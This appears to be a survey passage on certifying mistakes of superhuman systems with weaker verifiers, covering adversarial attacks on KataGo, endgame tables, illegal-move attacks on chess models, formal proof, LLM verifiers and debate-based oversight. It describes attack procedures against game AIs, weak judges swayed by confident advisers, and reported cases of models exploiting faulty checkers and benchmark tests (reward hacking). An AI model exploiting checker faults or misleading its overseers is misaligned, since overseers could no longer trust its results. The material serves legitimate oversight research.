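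For CDK2, a well-studied protein, all four models left the ligand in nearly the same place after the change to glycine. Three of the models gave similar results for a second protein, MEK1, even though that structure hadn't been in their training data. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with their ligands. After each kind of change, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Its confidence score was little help in detecting these errors. Among predictions that scored above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its old place, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

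These rules come from physics and chemistry and are less exact than the symmetry of a chessboard. A ligand might still rest loosely in a pocket lined with glycine. The test with phenylalanine is more convincing because several predictions placed atoms of the ligand and the protein on top of each other. Atoms can't overlap this way in a real structure, so the verifier can identify which answer is wrong.

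Masters and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on patterns from their training data than on physics. A separate benchmark, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, supports this explanation. It found that such models' accuracy depends strongly on how closely a new case resembles their training data.

### Wrong answers that pass

A program can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. An engine that rated every chess position a draw would satisfy all four of Fluri and colleagues' rules. A forecaster with a detailed but mistaken picture of the world could satisfy all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules, because the laws of probability don't determine which events are likely.

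Strong programs can also be consistently wrong. If KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups wherever they lie on the board, rotating the board will produce the same wrong evaluation, and the symmetry check will miss the error. The recommended-move rule would probably expose the problem eventually, because KataGo's estimated win rate has to collapse by the time it loses the group. A verifier following the game would see the drop and know that KataGo had misjudged the game somewhere, but the decisive mistake might lie many moves earlier. To locate it, he would need evidence from outside the program, such as the exact databases that exist for chess endgames.

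## Checking by game results, exact solutions and formal proof

A finished game provides some outside evidence, because a verifier can work out who won by applying the rules to the final board, without understanding the moves that led there. If an opponent keeps beating a Go program, he can conclude that it is making mistakes somewhere without needing an examiner to confirm it.

A single loss doesn't prove that the program made a losing mistake, because its side may have had no way to win from the start. In Go, White usually receives 6.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw. The same colour therefore wins every perfectly played game from an empty board, so an opponent who beats the program with both colours proves that it made at least one losing mistake.

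Wang and colleagues trained attackers to win such games against KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally improve by playing copies of themselves. Each attacker instead played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which let it find moves that work only because KataGo replies badly. Training began against older, weaker versions of KataGo, because an attacker that loses every game learns little.

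### A win that depended on the scoring rules

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. It secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead on points.

The result depended on how the computer counted. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The attacker's scattered stones had no hope of survival, but they were still on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. (Wang and colleagues' version also removed some dead stones, but only from areas that an algorithm could prove completely safe.)

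Lan and colleagues objected that games are not usually decided by these rules, and that the attacker "still loses to KataGo based on realistic judgments". Wang and colleagues answered that they had configured KataGo to play by these rules, which were also the most common in its training. They had switched off the optional features that make it pass early, as human players do.

The score certifies that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to play, but not that it misjudged the position under the scoring human players use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it expected to win by about 134 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by 86. Under human scoring, its expectation might have been roughly right. The weakness disappeared once KataGo searched at least 32 positions per move.

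### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training, and the new attacker found the weakness with ring-shaped groups. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
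2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole group, before KataGo reacts.

This attack met the scoring objection because the attacker captures KataGo's stones, so players don't have to agree on whether the ring is dead. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

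The attacker kept winning when KataGo searched far longer than it needs to beat any human:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, early passing blocked | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, early passing blocked | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, passing allowed | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits, passing allowed | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, passing allowed | 72% | 50 |

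The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 83%. A search of that length takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

### Whether the attacker is simply a better player

An attacker could beat KataGo by playing better Go, but Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They therefore looked for a cycle of wins like the one in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats strong humans and the attacker beats KataGo, so if weak humans beat the attacker, it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

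Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points in both of their games. These are only four games, and the attackers predicted his replies with KataGo's network, which modeled him poorly. Better evidence comes from a public Go server, where the cyclic attacker played over 2,300 games in a month and ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

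People can also carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should let a top human beat anyone.

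Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. Without retraining, the computer attacker won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which searched up to 40,000 positions per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It used KataGo's network to predict their replies, while Pelrine could adapt the general plan to each opponent. His success makes the weakness easier to certify, because a person who can set the trap on purpose can also explain it to a weaker player.

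### Defended versions of KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 a new version had won all 50 games against the original attacker, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended versions. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it searched 100,000.

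Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. Their "gift" attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, by setting up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, so a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. The attack was less effective against longer searches.

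Like the passing attack, this attack depends on a particular rule, but it is harder to dismiss. KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but a cyclic attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. The attacker won by capturing stones, so that figure doesn't depend on Go players' judgments.

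Tseng and colleagues also trained their own defended version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker to find weaknesses, then trained KataGo against it. The final version usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had at least 16 visits, but the attacker from the last round won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended version, won 81% of games at 512 visits. A version with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, also lost to cyclic attacks.

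The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's public training has continued, so the 56% may not apply to versions released in 2025 and 2026. Even if a newer version beat every known attacker, it might still lose to a new one.

### Finding the move that lost the game

The final score shows that KataGo made a losing mistake, but not where. To find it, an expert on Wang and colleagues' team went through ten games that KataGo had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move. In each, he identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more time in those positions:

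| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

In all five positions examined from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given 1 billion visits.

These results again rest on human judgment. The expert decided which position was the last chance and which moves would have won, and for the ten games he deliberately chose positions where the difference was clear. His analysis is probably sound, because ring-shaped groups are easy for people to read. But to confirm it, an amateur has to follow the analysis, not just count the score.

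### Endgame tables

In chess positions with very few pieces, a computer can grade each move exactly. It starts by listing every position with, say, four pieces and marking those that are checkmate. Then it works backwards, marking a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can't mark any more positions, and the rest are draws.

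The result is an endgame table, or *tablebase*. Anderson and colleagues point out that tables allow perfect play by lookup, while ordinary engines usually can't guarantee that a move is good. Storage limits the method to positions with few pieces. The seven-piece tables they describe need more than a hundred terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

A verifier can check the table with a short program. The program confirms that every position marked as won in $n$ moves has a move to a position that the opponent loses in $n-1$, and that every move from a lost position leads to one the opponent wins. This is much simpler than judging a chess position, and a neural network's mistakes can't affect it.

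Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used such tables to grade Leela Chess Zero. They tested it on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, in which the player to move could make a mistake. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for each type of endgame gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
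|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Fully trained | 47,586 | 714 |

Using its best network and a search, Leela made a mistake in about 1 in 29,000 positions. All 714 errors are certain, even if it isn't obvious why the moves are wrong.

In one of the positions, White has a pawn one step away from becoming a queen, and Black has a rook. Two king moves win for White, but Leela chose a third, which only draws, and kept choosing it until it had searched about 12,000 positions. An examiner with 800 simulations, like Lan and colleagues', could have accepted the same mistake, because the network overrated the resulting position.

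Some tables also ignore the rule that a chess player can claim a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. In principle, such a table could mark a position as won when a player could claim a draw. Anderson and colleagues found that the effect on their study was negligible, and Haque and colleagues left the question for later work. As with the passing attack, the verifier has to check that the exact answer was computed under the rules used in the game.

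In positions the tables don't cover, a forced checkmate can provide the same certainty. The winning side needs one good move at each turn, and the verifier confirms that every possible reply still leads to mate. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela missed a forced mate after searching 60 million positions. About 92.5% of the search followed a capture, and only 7.4% followed the check that the engine needed to explore. A person can confirm a written-out mate with far less work than Leela's search took.

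### Nim and the formula for winning

Nim is one of the few games that a person can solve exactly with pencil and paper. The players start with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player chooses one heap and removes one or more counters from it. The player who takes the last counter wins.

To find out who should win, write the size of each heap in binary and add up each column without carrying. If the result is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise he can win. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5,

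$$011 \oplus 100 \oplus 101 = 010,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for this kind of addition. The result isn't zero, so the player to move can win. He takes two counters from the heap of three, which leaves 1, 4 and 5:

$$001 \oplus 100 \oplus 101 = 000.$$

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its results against its own earlier versions improved during training in all three games, although they levelled off with seven heaps. Comparison with the formula for perfect play showed that it had learned little in the seven-heap game. Its network chose a winning move hardly more often than a random player and told won positions from lost ones with about 50% accuracy, compared with over 60% for six heaps and 90% for five.

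Anyone can also use the formula to check the grading. The five-heap game has 3,840 positions, and the player to move loses in 384 of them. A program that called every position a win would also be right 90% of the time, so a 90% score is poor evidence that the network learned the game. On a uniform sample of seven-heap positions, calling every position a win would be right about 94% of the time. A network with 50% accuracy did worse than this simple program, unless its sample had unusually many lost positions.

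Zhou and Riis distinguish between a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert", which finds the best move in any legal position. If a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, a program can memorise the winning first move, which is to remove the whole heap of two. In later positions, the right move depends on whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, which neural networks often find hard to learn. Game results mainly measure whether a program is a champion. Lan and colleagues' altered Go boards test whether it is an expert, but no formula gives the correct moves in Go.

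### Illegal moves

A verifier who can't tell a good chess move from a bad one may still know which moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used legality to test 24 models that had learned chess only from lists of moves. The models work like small language models, predicting the next move from only the text of the moves played so far.

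In ordinary tests, the models with the most training data predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then played against the models with an attacker that made only legal moves. At each turn, it chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. They ran the attack from 1,000 different openings against each of the 24 models, and every model made illegal moves.

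One of the most reliable models had trained on 16 million human games. The attack succeeded in just under 40% of games that began with an opening from the model's training data, 67% of games that began with 20 random legal moves, and 86% of games that began with 60. The model had apparently learned what people usually play better than it had learned the rules.

Both parts of such an example can be certified from the rules of the game. The input is fair because every earlier move was legal, and the answer is wrong because the reply was illegal. Anyone who knows how the pieces move could check this. But checking legality does not catch a legal move that loses the game, and programs such as KataGo and Leela rule out illegal moves before they choose. Even the strongest of these 24 models was a small system trained for research, so the study shows how to certify errors with a weak verifier, not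 that superhuman programs make them.

### Formal proof

Mathematics has a similar check for whole arguments. In a system such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules. It doesn't have to find the proof or judge whether it is plausible. Users who couldn't have proved the theorem themselves can rely on the result if they trust the checker, which is much smaller and simpler than the system that wrote the proof.

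This works well when the target is right. To certify that its answer is wrong, the verifier needs a proof of the opposite. Suppose a target claims that $n^2 + n + 41$ is a prime number for every whole number $n$ from zero upwards, and the checker rejects its proof. The rejection certifies that the proof is faulty, but the claim could still be true, since people often give bad proofs of true theorems. The case $n = 40$ settles the matter, because

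$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 \times 41.$$

Not every false claim has such a short refutation. Proving the opposite may be as hard as proving any other theorem, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics. A failed search for a refutation is therefore little evidence about whether the target was right.

Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what the target meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. Suppose a target correctly says that $(a - b) + b = a$ for all integers, but somebody translates this into a statement about Lean's natural numbers. The translated equation fails for $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, because the left side is 3. The checker would accept a valid proof that the translated statement is false, and the target would appear to have made an error that the translation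 introduced.

A checker saves the most reading when a proof is long and its statement is short. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, is the claim that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from a known family, lie on a single line. If a checker accepted a very long proof of it, mathematicians would have to read the formal version of that claim, the definitions it uses, and any extra assumptions, instead of the proof. Disproving the hypothesis would take a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that a zero outside that family lies off the line.

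## Weaker programs and language models as verifiers

Most problems have no endgame table or formal proof to settle them, and some have no human experts either. Lan and colleagues faced this in NoGo and used a weaker program as the verifier. NoGo is played with Go's board and stones, but captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses.

### A verifier that lost every game

The target was an AlphaZero-style network without search, and the examiner was the same network with 800 simulations. The verifier was an older kind of program with no neural network. It judged a position by playing it out many times, largely at random, and counting the wins. With 1,000 simulations per move, it lost all 1,000 of its games against the target.

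Lan and colleagues searched about 10,000 altered positions from each of 20 games that the target had played against itself on a 9 by 9 board. In 10 of the games, they found a position where the target made a bad move and the verifier could confirm the mistake. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 30% to 70%.

A program can lose every game and still be right about most moves, because one mistake may be enough to lose. Suppose the verifier finds a good move 80% of the time, and each game has 30 turns on which a bad move would lose. The chance that it finds a good move on all 30 is $0.8^{30} \approx 0.0012$, or about one game in 800.

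The attack also needs only one error per game that the verifier can confirm. The verifier does not depend on the target's training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to share the network's blind spots. If the examiner and the verifier both rate a move as an error, that is better evidence than either estimate alone.

This evidence is still not proof. As in the study with amateurs, Lan and colleagues don't mention a control with correct moves, so the verifier's false-alarm rate is unknown. With 10,000 positions to choose from, the attack might have found some that the examiner and the verifier both misjudged. An exact search to the end of the game could have settled at least the late positions. The experiment also attacked only the network without search, so it doesn't show that a weak program can confirm the subtler errors of a target that searches.

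### Language models that check stronger ones

A language model can check another model's answer by working through the problem and then giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* tested 15 models as verifiers and used the same 15 to produce the answers. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the average success rate measured the problem's difficulty. Without seeing the answer key, the verifiers then judged eight answers from each model to each problem, half of them wrong where possible.

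The study reports how often a verifier accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. Certifying an adversarial example depends on the second rate, because a verifier that accepted everything would score 100% on the first and never find an error.

Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct answer. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Anyone collecting adversarial examples would record each wrongful rejection as an error by the target.

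Verifiers detected far fewer errors when the answers came from stronger models, but they accepted correct answers at about the same rate. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

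A small verifier sometimes did as well as a large one. The study discarded the answers each verifier rejected and measured how much the success rate improved among the rest. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed when the answering model was strong and when the problems were very easy or very hard. But in those cases neither verifier improved the success rate by more than about 10 percentage points. Easy problems had few wrong answers to reject, and on hard ones even the better verifiers judged mathematics answers with only about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A weaker verifier therefore isn't trustworthy just because it performs as well as a stronger one.

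Verifiers also differ in which mistake they tend to make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On a different test, a specialised scoring model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The second model might be useful for keeping bad answers out of a training set, but it would be a poor judge of adversarial examples because it rejects so many correct answers.

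Such rates also depend on where the errors come from. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make, so a fair test has to use the target's own errors.

### How debate could help a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two strong systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. Each system tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

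They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. The judge doesn't want to check all 16 numbers, so he asks her to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says 4 and 3. Bob accepts the first number and disputes the second, and the process repeats:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it |
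|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. Since 15 equals $3 \times 5$, Alice's original claim was false. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number.

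More generally, let $q$ be the question, $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ the statements that Alice and Bob make in turn, and $H$ the judge's final check. Alice can win against any opponent if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

In words, she can open with a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can answer him, and so on until the judge's check comes out in her favour. Irving and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Without the debate, a judge of the same ability could confirm only answers that come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues call the debate result an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges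 aren't algorithms.

Their example from Go is close to the problem of certifying a bad move. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, but another copy of the program can show a countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game. The novice then counts the score. The game covers only one line of play, so it is good evidence only if both sides played well. If both copies misjudge a ring-shaped group, the game may not expose the mistake.

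With Lan and colleagues' hint, an amateur who can't evaluate the whole board only has to compare E1 with E11. When that comparison is still too hard, a debate could narrow the dispute further. In their example of a large white group that died after the target played elsewhere, one program could show Black's attack and another White's best defence, until the stones were captured or clearly safe. The amateurs in the study were not shown such a continuation.

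Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, using as the judge a small network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit, then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

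This judge lacked information, while a verifier facing a superhuman system usually has all the information but can't interpret it. Irving and colleagues also warn that people may cling to their existing beliefs, and that a dispute over a long proof may end at a step that uses terms the judge has never seen.

### A test with five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a more relevant experiment, because its judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, gave an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, known as *consultancy*, the same judge heard only the proposer.

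The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact solution determined whether each answer was right.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with a score called macro-F1. For wrong answers, let $P$ be the share of the judge's rejections that are justified and $R$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The score for that class is

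$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 averages it with the matching score for correct answers. The last two columns of the table show the judge's two kinds of mistake as a percentage of all tasks, first with consultancy and then with debate:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Gain from debate, in points | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0 / 8.7 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
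| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3 / 8.3 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7 / 18.5 | 2.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5 / 13.5 | 4.6 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 / 14.9 | 10.3 / 7.5 |

Of the five differences, only the three large gains are statistically significant. Where debate helped, it mainly helped the judges reject wrong answers, which a verifier must do to certify an adversarial example. By a rough calculation from the published error rates, the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected 39% of the wrong programs with consultancy and 67% with debate. The share of its rejections that were justified rose from about 75% to 84%.

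The Gemini pair is the clearest example of a weak judge confirming errors. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles. With the critic's help, it rejected 35 of the 45 wrong answers and none of the 75 correct ones. Because the number of puzzles was small, its true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 4%.

Proposers in these tests were wrong on about a quarter to two-fifths of the tasks, but adversarial examples are much rarer among altered inputs. Even with a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected about 4.6% of correct programs. A search for adversarial examples would therefore need something else to filter the candidates first, because false alarms could otherwise outnumber real examples.

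### When the judge doesn't check

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time with consultancy but only 31% of the time when a critic took part.

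In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input. The judge drew up a table of test results in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge then declared the answer correct with 99% confidence.

On the puzzles, the usual failure was to adopt the proposer's framing. The judge took the rule that the proposer had described and confirmed that the answer followed it, without checking whether the rule fitted the example grids. Elasky and colleagues report this pattern in 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong puzzle answer. In one consultancy, Opus 4.6 described its answer as four copies of the input, some of them reflected. Opus 4.5 checked the rows against that description and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's own examples contradicted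 the description. (Another language model sorted the verdicts into these categories, and people have not yet checked its sorting, so the percentages are approximate.)

The most useful critiques gave the judge something specific to test. One problem asked for a rooted tree with $n$ vertices whose subtree sizes, counting one subtree for each vertex, add up to a given number $s$. The program treated every $s \ge n$ as possible, but the critic argued that the sum must be at least $2n - 1$. The judge tried $n = 3$ and found that the smallest possible sum is $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, so the program was wrong to accept $s = 3$. A person could certify this error by drawing the trees with three vertices. Without the critic, the same judge had mostly repeated the problem's sample cases and accepted the program.

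Asking a judge to look for errors can also make it invent them. The original instructions told judges to find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. In one debate, both debaters accurately described how a correct program worked, but the Qwen judge claimed that the program overwrote the last item of a list, which the line just above the alleged bug prevented. Critics also invented objections, wrongly rejecting 3.0% to 10.7% of all programs, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle answers. A verifier could expose most of these invented errors by running the program on the alleged failing input, without having to trust the critic or the judge.

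Simpler instructions without these demands improved the Qwen judge's results with consultancy and reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable. Under the original instructions, replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters reduced the gain to 3.3 points, because the larger judge needed less help.

In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of the tasks. One good objection was usually enough, and more rounds didn't help a judge that failed to check it. These results support using a hint more than the step-by-step narrowing that Irving and colleagues described.

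### Mixed results elsewhere

Debate has often done better when the judge lacks information. Elasky and colleagues contrast two 2024 studies. Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when weak judges saw the same material as the debaters. The verifier can see the whole Go position, so the study by Kenton and colleagues is the closer comparison.

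Hearing from a single adviser can make a judge less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate when an adviser argued for the right answer, and much less accurate when the adviser argued confidently for the wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A superhuman target defending its own move would be a single, strong adviser, so its explanation shouldn't count as evidence that the move was right.

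Cooperation between models may help the weakest judges more than debate does. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two adviser models work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method is risky for certifying errors because two models that share a mistake may agree on it and leave the judge with no objection to check.

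*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Debate helped people correct their judgments, but in most settings weaker language models did not improve comparably. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The improvement among people is encouraging for human verifiers, but overall accuracy doesn't show how often a judge calls a correct answer wrong.

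## How automatic checks pass invalid examples

Like the guessing judge described earlier, a checker that sometimes rejects correct answers can produce more false adversarial examples than real ones. The problem grows as the target improves, because the target makes fewer errors while the checker may still reject correct answers at the same rate.

Let $\pi$ be the share of the target's answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of those wrong answers that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, known as its false-alarm rate. Then

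$$\text{share of flagged answers that are really wrong} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million answers, it would flag:

| Target's error rate | Real errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
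| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Catching more errors hardly helps. Even if the checker caught every error, only 1% of its flags in the last row would mark real errors. For half the flags to be correct, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would require testing the checker on about 33,000 correct answers with no false alarms.

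The checker may also catch fewer errors as the target improves. In the earlier comparison of language models, a verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a stronger model's. Lowering $s$ from 0.9 to 0.17 reduces the share in the second row from 48% to 15%.

### Searches that reward disagreement

An attack makes this worse because it looks for inputs on which the target and the checker disagree. Let $y$ be the right value of a position. If the target's estimate is $v = y + e_T$ and the checker's is $V = y + e_C$, then

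$$v - V = e_T - e_C.$$

Subtracting the checker's estimate from the target's cancels out the right value, so a large gap shows only that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. A search that keeps the examples with the largest gaps will collect the checker's errors along with the target's.

Long searches give the checker more chances to pass an invalid example. If each check independently has probability $f$ of doing so, the chance of at least one such error in $n$ checks is $1-(1-f)^n$. Lan and colleagues' attack on KataGo at 50 simulations called the checker about 42,000 times per game. If 1 in 10,000 of those calls passed an invalid example, the attack would appear to succeed in 98% of games even against a perfect target. At 1 in a million, the figure would be 4%.

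Lan and colleagues don't report the examiner's false-alarm rate. It may be very low, because their definition requires several estimates to be wrong at once, and the hint keeps the examiner from overlooking the original move. But the examiner tends to make the same errors on similar positions, so its errors aren't independent. The best evidence comes from the amateurs, who confirmed every bad move they were shown from networks without search. They could not confirm 30% of the examples from searching programs, and some of those may be the examiner's mistakes.

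*Checking the Checkers* separates random errors in automatic checks from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Systematic errors are more dangerous because an attacker can learn to trigger them. In one study the paper covers, an attacker looked for software fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed a benchmark's tests. The attacker found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

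Training can have the same effect. In another study from the review, researchers trained a language model with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". By the end, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. A similar fault that occurred only half the time did not have this effect.

### Flawed tests and answer keys

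Benchmarks have the same problem when researchers count every failed question as the model's mistake. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real projects. The model has to repair the code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems. The tests for 35.5% required details that a correct repair didn't need, the tests for 18.8% checked features that the description didn't include, and 5.1% had other faults.

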